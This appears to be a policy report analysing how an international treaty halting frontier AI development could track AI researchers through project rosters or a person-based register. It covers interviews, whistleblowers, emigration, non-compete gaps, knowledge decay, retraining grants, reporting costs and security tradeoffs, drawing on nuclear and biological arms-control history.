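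The calculation assumes that selection is random, that all 50 are on the register and that one interview's result does not affect another's. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often such an interview would succeed. Over five years, the chance of detection with 5,000 names would rise to about 71% if each year were independent. It would probably be lower, because someone who has lied successfully once is likely to succeed again, and the state can coach the whole team.

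Recruiting outside the register protects the state much better. If only 10 of the 50 people are registered, the yearly chance of exposure falls from 22% to about 5%.

False alarms are a problem too. With 5,000 names, the verifier can expect one real exposure about every four years. If 2% of innocent interviewees gave suspicious answers, there would be about five false alarms every year, or twenty for each real exposure. If the inspectorate treated every suspicious answer as evidence, the states it inspected would soon lose patience.

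The verifier can do far better if it knows roughly whom to interview. Suppose other evidence narrows the search to 500 people, including all 50 on the project. Interviewing 250 of them would give a 92% chance of exposing the project, with the same 10% success rate. The choice of interviewees therefore matters more than the number of interviews. One way to choose them is to look for experts who are no longer where they would be expected to be.

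### Experts who drop out of sight

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research. The physicist Rudolf Peierls retold the story in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books.

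Flyorov reasoned well, but his letter seems to have had less influence than his reasoning deserved. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. The missing papers were also only one clue, since Soviet intelligence had obtained a secret British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Their absence could not show where the Americans were working or how far they had got.

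The same inference would be harder to make about AI. Flyorov could draw a conclusion from silence because nuclear physicists had been publishing freely until then. Many AI companies already publish little about their best methods. If a treaty banned frontier research, law-abiding researchers would stop publishing on it too, and their silence would look the same as that of researchers who continued in secret.

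Information about where people work should be more reliable. In an oral history interview for the American Institute of Physics, Peierls described checking on German physicists by reading the university lecture lists that a German journal printed each semester. Almost all were in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. One exception was Werner Heisenberg, who was not lecturing. Peierls trusted the lists because a false entry would have attracted local attention when students turned up and found no lecturer.

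Both observations fit what is now known. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by the CIA analyst Lowenhaupt, names Heisenberg among the leaders of the German programme and describes its official support as "paltry". Germany had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. A verifier with a register could make the same kind of check. It should prefer records that local people would contradict if they were false, such as a teaching timetable, to the state's statement of where someone works.

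Lowenhaupt mainly describes a longer search for named experts. From 1945, American and British intelligence tried to track the German scientists whom the Soviet Union had recruited for its atomic programme, a few leading figures with well over a hundred technicians. Analysts mostly knew the scientists' specialities, which gave them an idea of what each group might be doing, but finding them took years of work on intercepted letters. The analysts placed one group near Kyshtym in the Urals partly by comparing the letter writers' complaints about the weather with Soviet weather charts.

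Searching for the experts by name helped analysts locate a Soviet uranium plant, but they needed evidence about materials to confirm what it was. A letter from Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on making uranium metal, showed that he was in Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. A shipping document for three freight-car loads of calcium, which factories can use to make uranium metal, then confirmed that the town had a uranium plant. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts had to conclude that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor to produce plutonium.

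Even so, the first Soviet test in August 1949 surprised them, because plutonium production was much further along than they had suspected. It took them until 1951 to trace the group near Kyshtym, where a reactor had made the plutonium for that bomb. The Germans were only part of the programme, which Igor Kurchatov ran with senior Soviet physicists. An AI project could finish in less time than these searches took. If it already had its chips, there would also be no shipment to detect like the trainload of calcium.

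### Choosing people who won't talk

The obvious objection is that the state chooses who works on its project and can pick people who are loyal, unregistered, or both.

Loyalty may be easier to find than it seems. Peierls writes that many of the scientists on the Soviet bomb had no affection for Stalin's regime but thought their country needed the weapon to restore the balance with the West. Similarly, AI researchers who disliked their government might still keep its secret if they believed a rival was cheating. Fear can also work. Stalin's secret police had a list of the bomb project's scientific leaders to arrest if the tests failed.

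But vetting can fail, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the United States had tested one. A covert project stays secret only if every member stays silent, so each additional person adds to the risk of exposure.

Baker and colleagues think the number and loyalty of accomplices determine whether whistleblower programmes work. They point out that some kinds of cheating are hard to confine to a few people. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told them that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Building a hidden data centre underground would also tend to require more accomplices than building one in the open.

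Many of these accomplices would be on neither kind of list. The electrician who wires an underground data centre is not an AI expert, and a covert project has no roster to put her on. A channel that lets anyone report a violation would include her. Suppose each of the 50 people on a covert project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, without any interviews. The 1% is a guess, like the 10% above, but the calculation helps explain why Scher ranks whistleblowers above interviews for finding covert projects.

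Financial rewards might raise that 1%. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards to people in any job, although someone under constant surveillance might have no safe way to claim one.

### Moving to a country outside the treaty

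A researcher can also move abroad. In a LessWrong post about states that refuse to join its proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of arrivals could make a large difference to a foreign programme. Riehl's case supports this. He went to the Soviet Union in 1945 with six colleagues, and after the 1949 nuclear test the government made him a Hero of the Soviet Union for his contribution. The United States and Britain had been trying to prevent such moves, and had interned ten of Germany's leading nuclear scientists in England.

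Neither model lets the verifier question anyone in a country that has not joined, but they differ in what the verifier knows beforehand. If an engineer goes abroad straight from a declared project, her roster entry shows that she has left and perhaps where she went. If she spends a year at a university first, a verifier relying on a simple project-based rule will already have lost track of her. A person-based register with a duty to report job changes would show the move whenever it happened. It would also show if eight other specialists had left for the same country that spring, which could point to a member state secretly moving its research offshore, a possibility the MIRI team also raises.

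The draft treaty includes measures to make such moves less attractive. Member states and their people may not fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team wants researchers to know that they could face arrest even if they move to a non-member state. The treaty would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such states, and it would fund safer research work for former AI developers, making them more expensive for anyone else to hire.

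Like person-based coverage, the ban on helping still applies to people who move abroad, but it covers everyone and needs no register. However, a government can't arrest a violator while she stays abroad under another state's protection, and the wording may not cover a citizen of a non-member state who trained in California and then went home.

The MIRI team therefore relies heavily on denying chips to countries outside the agreement. An expert who moves to a country with few chips can still run small experiments, which were enough to introduce about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. But she would have trouble testing new ideas at scale or training a frontier model. The team accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a poorly equipped country many years. If the team is right, departures matter most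 when experts go to countries that already have large data centres.

### When the chips become too few to find

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification. Six include satellite surveillance and five include whistleblower protection. Only two include monitoring of researchers' employment, and Aaron Scher is the lead author of both, so the idea is still close to being one research group's.

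Their wider findings suggest why others may come to accept it. They divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keeping newly made chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing power, because the other two tasks involve chips the verifier already knows about.

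Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s going undetected. They estimate that around a million AI chips have no traceable owner.

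Person-based coverage may not be able to take over as chip checks weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources become less useful too. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about cases where a violator spreads its training over a very large number of small machines, because they expect it to need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

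Both arguments can be right, because they describe different projects. A network of thousands of scattered computers may need hundreds of people to run it, while a container of chips may need ten. In the example with 5,000 names and 250 interviews, a covert team of ten registered experts would have about a 5% chance of being exposed each year, compared with 22% for a team of 50. Person-based coverage would then be one of the few checks left against a small team, but it would be less effective than against a large one.

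## What happens to people between projects?

AI researchers change jobs often, and some spend months or years away from any declared project. During that time, a simple project-based rule gives the verifier no right to question them, while person-based coverage continues if somebody reports where they go.

### One engineer under both rules

Suppose a treaty sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and an engineer in London works on pretraining for a declared project. She resigns on 30 June 2029. Her contract has a non-compete clause that stops her from joining a rival for nine months, which she spends at home on full pay. In April 2030 she joins a start-up that trains a model on 2,000 H100s for 90 days. The run takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold, so the start-up has nothing to declare. In April 2031 she moves to a government laboratory.

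| Period | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Declared project, until 30 June 2029 | Covered. The developer lists her on its roster, and the verifier can interview her about the project. | Covered. A national agency keeps her on its register, and the verifier knows her employer and speciality. |
| Paid leave, July 2029 to March 2030 | Not covered. The developer reports her departure, and nobody reports anything after that. | Covered. She tells the agency that she has stopped work, and the verifier can still interview her. |
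| Start-up, April 2030 to March 2031 | Not covered. The start-up has no declared project and keeps no roster. | Covered. She reports the new job, and the verifier can ask her what she does there. |
| Government laboratory, from April 2031 | Covered only if the laboratory declares a project and lists her. | Covered. The government has to name its own laboratory as her employer. |

Under the project-based rule, the verifier hears nothing about her for 21 months, even though everybody has obeyed the treaty. If the laboratory declares a project, her name reappears on a roster in April 2031 and an interviewer can ask about the gap. If it doesn't, the verifier learns nothing more about her after the notice of her departure in 2029.

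Person-based coverage gives the verifier a record of each move, but the last entry is the least reliable because it comes from the government that runs the laboratory. If the laboratory were hiding a project, the government might report that a researcher working on it had gone to teach at a university. The verifier could at least test that claim, as Peierls did with the German lecture lists. Under the project-based rule, the government would not have to report where she had gone.

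Her paid leave also raises a drafting problem. An employer can keep someone on the payroll with no work to do, which British lawyers call garden leave, or it can end her employment and hold her to a non-compete clause. A treaty that covered people until their employment ended would cover the engineer in the first case but not the second, although she is at home in both. A simpler rule would cover her until she starts another job, with a time limit in case she never does.

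### How common the gaps are

Frontier developers lose a substantial share of their recruits within two years. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported retention rates calculated by the investment firm SignalFire: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025), these are the shares of new employees still at the company at the end of their second year. If people leave at a steady rate, the company loses about 11% of its remaining recruits each year at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta.

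For comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. The two measures differ because the retention rates include non-engineers, and because recent recruits tend to leave sooner than established staff.

Many people who left one project's roster would join another's. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those three companies would probably all have declared projects, so a project-based verifier would lose track of most of this 60% only during any paid leave. Some of the other 40% went to other large developers.

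These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people rosters would miss. Suppose 15% of technical staff leave each year and 40% of the leavers go somewhere without a declared project. With the earlier estimate of 5,000 technical staff at top companies, that is 300 people a year. If each is away for 21 months, like the engineer, about 525 are missing at any one time. Using Zeki's 20,900, which covers a broader set of jobs, gives about 2,200. The true number could be well below either, because the 40% comes from one company and includes people who joined other frontier developers. Neither dataset measures how long people stay away.

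Non-compete clauses explain some of the time between projects. According to Nolan's 2025 article, DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to clauses of six to 12 months, on their normal salaries. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) adds that the clauses applied especially to people on key projects such as Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to wait a full year. A verifier would most want to keep in touch with these key-project and senior researchers.

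Such gaps depend heavily on local law. California voids nearly all non-compete clauses, so an engineer in San Francisco can leave one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday. Chinese law allows clauses of up to two years. Britain may ban or shorten its own. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* lists the options the government published in November 2025, including a complete ban and a three-month limit for higher earners. In February 2026 the CMA, the British competition regulator, backed a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it. A three-month limit would cut the London engineer's gap by six months, unless her employer responded with longer garden leave.

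### Start-ups and returns

People also leave the rosters to found start-ups. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Earlier that year David Silver, who was behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion of initial funding.

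A company with that much money might not stay below a threshold for long. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $210 million. But a new company may spend its first year on small experiments, and some companies never need a large run. Until the first declared run, a project-based verifier would have no right to interview some of the best-known researchers in the field.

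A treaty body that tracks only projects might not know that a new company exists. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up in February 2025, according to Nolan. OpenAI's project rosters would have shown any of the 20 who worked on declared projects leaving one by one, with nothing to connect the departures. A register of people with a duty to report new jobs would have shown them all at the same unannounced company.

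People also return to labs they have left. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes how Barret Zoph left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, rejoined OpenAI, and was leaving it again by June. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, returned to Google when it paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, then left for OpenAI. Under a project-based rule, each return would produce a new roster entry, and the verifier would need a common identifier to connect it with the old one, like the registration number that US brokers keep when they change firms.

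### Departure notices and exit interviews

A project-based rule can close part of the gap by requiring the developer to report more when someone leaves. The departure notice could give the person's last day, role, reason for leaving and, if the company knows it, next employer. US brokerage firms file a similar notice, including the reason for leaving, when a broker's registration ends. For a treaty, the reason could matter as much as the date, since a verifier would want to hear from someone dismissed after questioning a training run.

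When a person leaves, the developer often won't know where she is going, and if she is starting nine months of leave, she may not know either. Somebody therefore has to send a second notice when she starts work again. If she has to send it, the rule works for any employer, but she can forget or ignore it. If her new employer has to send it, the employer needs a way to find out that she is covered. A treaty could require a notice from each, so that the verifier could notice if only one arrived.

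An exit interview would let the verifier question her while her memory is fresh. Scher notes that debriefings are common in fields that handle sensitive information. Those debriefings usually protect secrets, whereas a treaty interviewer would want to know whether the declared project matched what she saw. The interviewer could ask, for example, which other teams used the cluster or whether anyone had asked her to keep a job out of the logs.

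An employee may not speak candidly to the verifier on her last day of work if her employer will be paying her for the next nine months of leave. She may also need a reference from it. A second conversation after the leave ends would avoid some of this pressure, but the verifier can only insist on one if she is still covered then.

### Examples of coverage after departure

Taiwan's cross-strait act restricts travel to mainland China by people whose work on "national core key technologies" receives government funding above a set level, and the restriction lasts for three years after they leave that work. Before travelling, they must get approval from a panel that includes the interior ministry and the National Security Bureau. When they return, they must report to the body that employed or funded them, even if they have since left it.

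Taiwan News (2023) reported that the technology rules took effect on 28 April 2023, with fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (up to about US$325,000). The government announced the first 22 core technologies that December, according to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) in *Investing In... 2026*. They include semiconductor, space, defence and agricultural technologies.

The Taiwanese rule covers people who have worked on certain projects, and continues to cover them for a period after they leave. A similar rule would cover the London engineer during her leave, her year at the start-up and her first 15 months at the laboratory. But because the duty concerns travel, she would have to ask before flying to Shanghai but would not have to report her new job in her own country. The rule also leaves out privately funded work, which makes it a poor guide to whom an AI treaty should cover.

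Its provisions for former officials are more useful to drafters. If someone held a post involving state secrets, her former agency can extend the three years according to how sensitive the work was. For especially important security work, the agency can still require declarations before and after each trip after the approval period ends. An AI treaty could also reduce duties gradually, requiring interviews and job notices for a few years and then only an annual statement of where the person works.

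FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms, keeps a different power over people who leave. Under its by-law *Retention of Jurisdiction*, it can bring a complaint for two years after a broker's registration ends. The complaint must concern conduct that began before the broker left, or a failure to provide information that FINRA requested while it still had jurisdiction. JD Supra's *Does FINRA have jurisdiction over me* explains that FINRA can also demand documents and testimony during this time.

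If the old firm amends its departure notice within the two years to disclose possible misconduct, the two years start again. For example, if a broker leaves on 1 July 2027 and the firm files such an amendment on 20 June 2029, FINRA keeps jurisdiction over the broker until June 2031, almost four years after the departure. During the added time, FINRA can also pursue unrelated conduct that it already knew about.

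FINRA's power fits the treaty's need for witnesses. A verifier that discovers in 2031 that a developer hid a run in 2029 will want to question people who have left since, and a restart rule would let it do so. Someone would have to decide what counts as new evidence, or the verifier could keep restarting the time limit on weak grounds. Enforcement would be harder than it is for FINRA, which can threaten to bar people from the brokerage industry. That threat is unlikely to sway someone who doesn't plan to return, and a treaty would have to rely on her home state to make her answer.

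### When the clock should start

A non-compete clause can last for much of the post-departure coverage period. If the engineer's coverage lasted one year from 30 June 2029, she would spend the first nine months at home, and coverage would end three months into her job at the start-up. For a senior researcher with a 12-month clause, coverage would end on the day she was free to work for a rival.

Starting the coverage period when the paid leave ends solves this problem, but a year is still too short for her. Coverage would end on 31 March 2031, the day before she joined the laboratory. A two-year period would include her first year there. A state willing to wait could still get around any fixed period by letting an engineer spend it in an ordinary job and recruiting her the day after it ends.

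A status that moves with the person would avoid a fixed end date. Her coverage could last until she had spent, say, three consecutive years outside AI development, and each new job in the field would restart the count. Employers would have to check a candidate's status when they hired her. If she emigrated to another member state, that state would take over her entry. In practice this is person-based coverage that begins with work on a covered project. A treaty would need to define "AI development" well enough for her to know when the three years had begun. Her year at the start-up should count as AI development, although the company had nothing to declare. A job maintaining a bank's customer-service chatbot is harder to classify.

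### How quickly knowledge ages

The case for letting coverage expire at all is that knowledge of AI goes out of date. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor g each year, a person who learns nothing new for t years falls behind by a factor of

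B = gᵗ

With g = 6, the methods she knew when she left need six times as much computation as the newest ones after a year, and 36 times as much after two. They need ten times as much after ln 10 / ln g years, or about 1.3 years. With g = 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, they need nine times as much after two years and ten times as much shortly afterwards.

Under a halt, the frontier would advance much more slowly. Scher guesses that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the present research effort. The table applies the upper figure to the sixfold rate, on the assumption that a tenth of the effort takes ten years to produce what full effort produces in one.

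| Situation | Efficiency gain each year | Gap after two years | Time until a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace, sixfold estimate | 6 times | 36 times | 1.3 years |
| Present pace, threefold estimate | 3 times | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| Halt, 10% of present effort | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 13 years |
| Halt, 1% of present effort | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 129 years |

The halt figures depend on a guess about effort and a simple assumption about how effort turns into progress. Automated research could make progress faster than the table shows. Even so, a three-year coverage period that seems reasonable today would be far too short under a halt. If a treaty closed every frontier project on 1 January 2030, coverage would end for everyone on those projects on 1 January 2033, when most of what they knew would still be close to the state of the art.

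AI companies' policies offer some evidence of how long new knowledge gives a competitor an advantage. DeepMind was willing to pay people for up to a year to keep them away from rivals. Nolan recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had also imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. At the sixfold rate, nine months of leave would put the engineer behind by a factor of about four, which is a serious handicap in a commercial race.

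A verifier has reason to be more cautious than a company. The calculation assumes that the researcher learns nothing during her leave, but she can read papers and study published models, and her year at the start-up will refresh much of what she knows. Some of her expertise may also lose value more slowly than the calculation implies. Axios observes that the most sought-after researchers can judge which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and can recruit other scientists. Someone who has kept a training run going across 30,000 chips will still know a lot about doing so three years later, even if the training method has changed.

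Her knowledge can also still be dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. If her 2029 project produced a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the same methods would produce a similar model in 2032 with the same amount of computation, and the chips would probably be cheaper. The ageing of her knowledge matters most if the verifier is worried that a rival might secretly take the lead, and much less if the treaty exists to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability.

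If an agreement permits supervised frontier training, it seems sensible for coverage to end two or three years after a person starts her next job. Her knowledge would then be well behind the frontier unless she had kept working in the field, in which case the count should restart. Under a halt, a review every few years would be better than an automatic end date. The reviewer could ask what she has worked on since and whether her old methods would still be enough to break the limits. Most people would probably stay covered for a decade or longer, so their routine duties would have to be light enough to be tolerable.

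### Paying people to do other work

Coverage lets a verifier know where former project staff are, but it doesn't give those staff a reason to refuse an offer from a covert project. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments tried to give its weapons scientists such a reason. The International Science and Technology Center, which Russia, Japan, the European Union and the United States ran jointly, paid them to do civilian research, mostly at the institutes where they already worked.

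The best evidence that such payments work comes from a survey of Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*.

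The finding is encouraging but has three weaknesses. The Russian atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear specialists who mattered most. The survey's funding also came through the centre's own programme, so respondents who hoped for more grants had a reason to sound loyal. Finally, what people say they would consider is only loosely related to what they would do if they received a real offer.

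It was also difficult to reach the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a related programme run by the Energy Department. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on the 97 projects it reviewed did not claim any weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the programme helped them attract and keep younger scientists, which was nearly the opposite of its purpose. A scheme that offers money will attract people who don't have the dangerous knowledge. A register that imposes duties will have the reverse problem, because some people who do have that knowledge will drop out of it.

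Old rosters could help an AI scheme avoid this mistake. If a treaty had required developers to list their staff for several years, officials could check whether an applicant had worked on pretraining, and in what role. Linking the payments to the register would also give people a reason to keep their entries up to date, because an engineer who receives a research grant each year has to tell the funder where she works.

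The cost of public grants would depend on the kind of treaty. While frontier companies are still hiring, grants could not compete for the most sought-after people. Nolan reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and that the company had offered retention bonuses of over $2 million on top of large equity awards. Under a halt, lawful employers would stop making such offers. Paying 5,000 people $300,000 each would then cost $1.5 billion a year, which is affordable for governments that have just closed an industry worth far more. A covert project could still outbid the grant, but it would have to offer a great deal to someone who already had a good salary and might go to prison for accepting.

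Even a successful scheme lasts only as long as the host government wants it. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, Russia signalled for more than a year that it would withdraw from the centre. It left in 2015, when many of the Soviet-era specialists had already retired. Under an AI halt, a government that withdrew after five years would remove from the scheme people whose knowledge was still nearly current.

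## What does each model cost in reporting, and who bears it?

Coverage that lasts a decade or longer will be acceptable only if the yearly burden is small. Somebody has to file the reports, the people covered give up some privacy and freedom, and the state gives a foreign verifier information it might prefer to keep secret. The paperwork is the easiest of these burdens to measure and probably the least important.

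| Cost | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Filing reports | The developer files for all its project staff, and the state forwards the rosters | Covered people or their employers report job changes, and a national agency keeps the register |
| Intrusion on individuals | Project staff bear it, mostly while they work on the project | Registered people bear it in every job, possibly for decades |
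| Disclosing sensitive information | The developer reveals the size and make-up of its teams | The state reveals where its experts work, including on lawful secret projects |

### How many reports?

Suppose ten developers have 5,000 people on their rosters in total. Each year a quarter of those people leave and the same number join, so the developers send 1,250 departure notices and 1,250 joining notices. If each developer also confirms its whole roster every three months, that adds 40 confirmations a year.

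Suppose a register contains the same number of people. Each person confirms their details once a year, and the quarter who change jobs send a second report. A register of 70,000, roughly the number who attend the top AI conferences, would produce 14 times as many reports.

| List | Calculation | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rosters with 5,000 people | 1,250 + 1,250 + 40 | 2,540 |
| Register of 5,000 people | 5,000 + 1,250 | 6,250 |
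| Register of 70,000 people | 70,000 + 17,500 | 87,500 |

The assumed turnover rate is higher than the retention figures for frontier developers suggest. With N people, D developers and yearly turnover t, the rosters produce 2tN + 4D reports and the register produces (1 + t)N. At 15% turnover, the rosters produce 1,540 reports and the smaller register produces 5,750. The totals would be equal only if turnover reached about 99%.

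The rosters need fewer reports mainly because one developer's confirmation covers 500 names on average, while each person on the register confirms their own entry. A treaty could let employers confirm register entries in bulk. If 4,000 of the 5,000 registered people worked for the ten developers, ten annual confirmations could replace 4,000, and the register would produce 2,260 reports a year, slightly fewer than the rosters. Who files the reports therefore affects their number at least as much as which model the treaty uses.

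The US Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories holding dangerous pathogens and toxins, gives a rough idea of how long each report would take. *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024), a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, allows one hour for a laboratory to amend its registration. At an hour per report, the rosters would take about one and a half full-time jobs, the smaller register just under four and the larger one about 51. A confirmation covering 500 names would take longer than an hour, but even a full week for each of the 40 would add only 1,600 hours. Governments could easily staff any of these totals, though checking whether the reports are true would take more work.

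### Who fills in the forms?

The Federal Select Agent Program puts most of the paperwork on institutions, as a roster would. A laboratory must register, and anyone who needs access to the pathogens must pass a government background check called a security risk assessment. The program reported 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with active assessments for 2024, or about 39 people per institution. The United States alone already vets more people than the smaller register would contain.

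The CDC estimates that the program's forms take 3,504 hours a year in total. Amendments account for 720 of those hours, because the CDC expects 144 institutions to file five each, at an hour apiece. The estimate looks low because it includes only one hour a year per institution for the security plan and one for training records. It also leaves out the time spent on the background checks themselves, which are likely to be the most intrusive part for the scientists being checked.

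The program denied access to 18 people in 2024, and nearly 500 times as many held a current approval. Some unsuitable people may never have applied, but almost all the vetting still fell on people who posed no problem. The paperwork also covers only laboratories that register. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes at least 100 discoveries of regulated pathogens or toxins in unregistered facilities since the rules took effect in 2003. An AI treaty would have the same problem with covert projects.

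States bear the reporting burden under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectors, but its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year through forms called confidence-building measures. For each main biodefence facility, a state reports the total number of staff, how many are military and civilian, and how many are scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff, but the form doesn't ask for a staff list. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes an example adapted from a German return. In the example, the German armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich has 65 staff, made up of 21 scientists, 38 technicians and six administrative and support staff.

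The staff section names nobody, but the same form asks for the facility's publications over the previous year, with their authors. A reader could therefore identify many of the 21 scientists from their papers.

Even headcounts take a lot of work to collect. The guide suggests that officials from different ministries meet in January, chase late replies in early February and have a draft by mid-March for the 15 April deadline. Each site may have to consult its personnel, finance, technical and building managers. *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) reports that members have repeatedly acknowledged that some states find the forms technically difficult to complete. The same history describes early confusion over funding, in which the UN said its regular budget would not pay for the exchange and the member states never explicitly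 agreed to pay for it.

*BWC confidence building measures* reports that until 2021, no more than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members submitted their forms in any year. According to the paper, disagreement over whether the forms are compulsory probably contributed, and the convention has no formal capacity to compile or summarise what states send in. An AI treaty would need to make reporting a clear legal duty and pay people to read the reports.

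Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme puts much more of the burden on individuals. According to the official guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, certain foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can work in sensitive technology fields. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026) records that the University of St Andrews will not confirm a student's acceptance until the checks are complete, and that her visa application has to wait as well.

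A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* (2022) records more than 49,000 applications to the scheme that year, of which 824 were still waiting beyond the target time. The oldest outstanding application had been waiting for 324 days, according to another 2022 answer on Parallel Parliament. The government hired more staff and began upgrading its computer system. By November 2025, it was processing 98% of applications within 30 working days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). But some scholars still waited as long as six months, the MP Wendy Chamberlain said in Times Higher Education's *'Serious failings' in UK security checks on researchers*.

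These delays are a good reason for an AI treaty to require notice of a job change rather than permission. If people on the smaller register needed approval for each of their 1,250 yearly job changes, and officials worked as fast as the British scheme, about 25 approvals a year would take more than 30 working days. On the larger register, about 350 would. An employer might withdraw its offer in that time. If the treaty required only notice, people could start a new job and send the form the next day.

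### What could an adversary learn?

The information a state gives away may matter far more to it than the hours it spends on forms. A state has to reveal information to prove that it complies, and an adversary may be able to use the same information against it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They argue that its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what the verifier needs, and how much the other side's intelligence services already know.

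If a state declares which laboratory a key engineer works at, a verifier can go there and check that her job is what the state says it is. A hostile intelligence service could use the same information to recruit her, break into her home network or, as in the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, attack her.

A list also reveals things that no single entry would. Suppose a dozen specialists in analysing underwater sound leave private companies within a year and join a naval laboratory. Their work may be lawful and have nothing to do with the treaty, but a rival reading a register of job changes would learn of a new submarine-detection programme. A project roster would not list them, because the navy has no declared training project. Person-based coverage is therefore a greater security risk for the state, since it follows people into work that the treaty was never meant to restrict.

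The secrets that rosters reveal are mostly companies' secrets. If a developer moved 60 of its 200 pretraining staff to a new reinforcement-learning project, the move would be useful information for its competitors. The developer would have to trust the verifier and its own government not to leak it.

States have rejected or obstructed verification for both kinds of reason. Saddam Hussein hindered UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. Harack and colleagues attribute the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification protocol largely to inspectors' need to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. States that would not accept such inspections did agree to exchange headcounts.

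The tradeoff is mild for many AI researchers. If an engineer lists her employer on a public profile and speaks at conferences, a register entry gives a foreign government almost nothing new. Harack and colleagues expect location data to matter much less to businesses than to armed forces. Most of the harm comes from reporting the small number of people with secret jobs, who are also the people a verifier most needs to know about.

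Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement might begin by exempting a few sites or computing workloads from some kinds of scrutiny. A treaty could apply the same idea to people and let each state withhold, say, 100 names. The verifier would know how many names were withheld, and the allowance could shrink over time. But an allowance of 100 names would easily cover a covert project of 50 people.

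### Headcounts, coded identities and records on request

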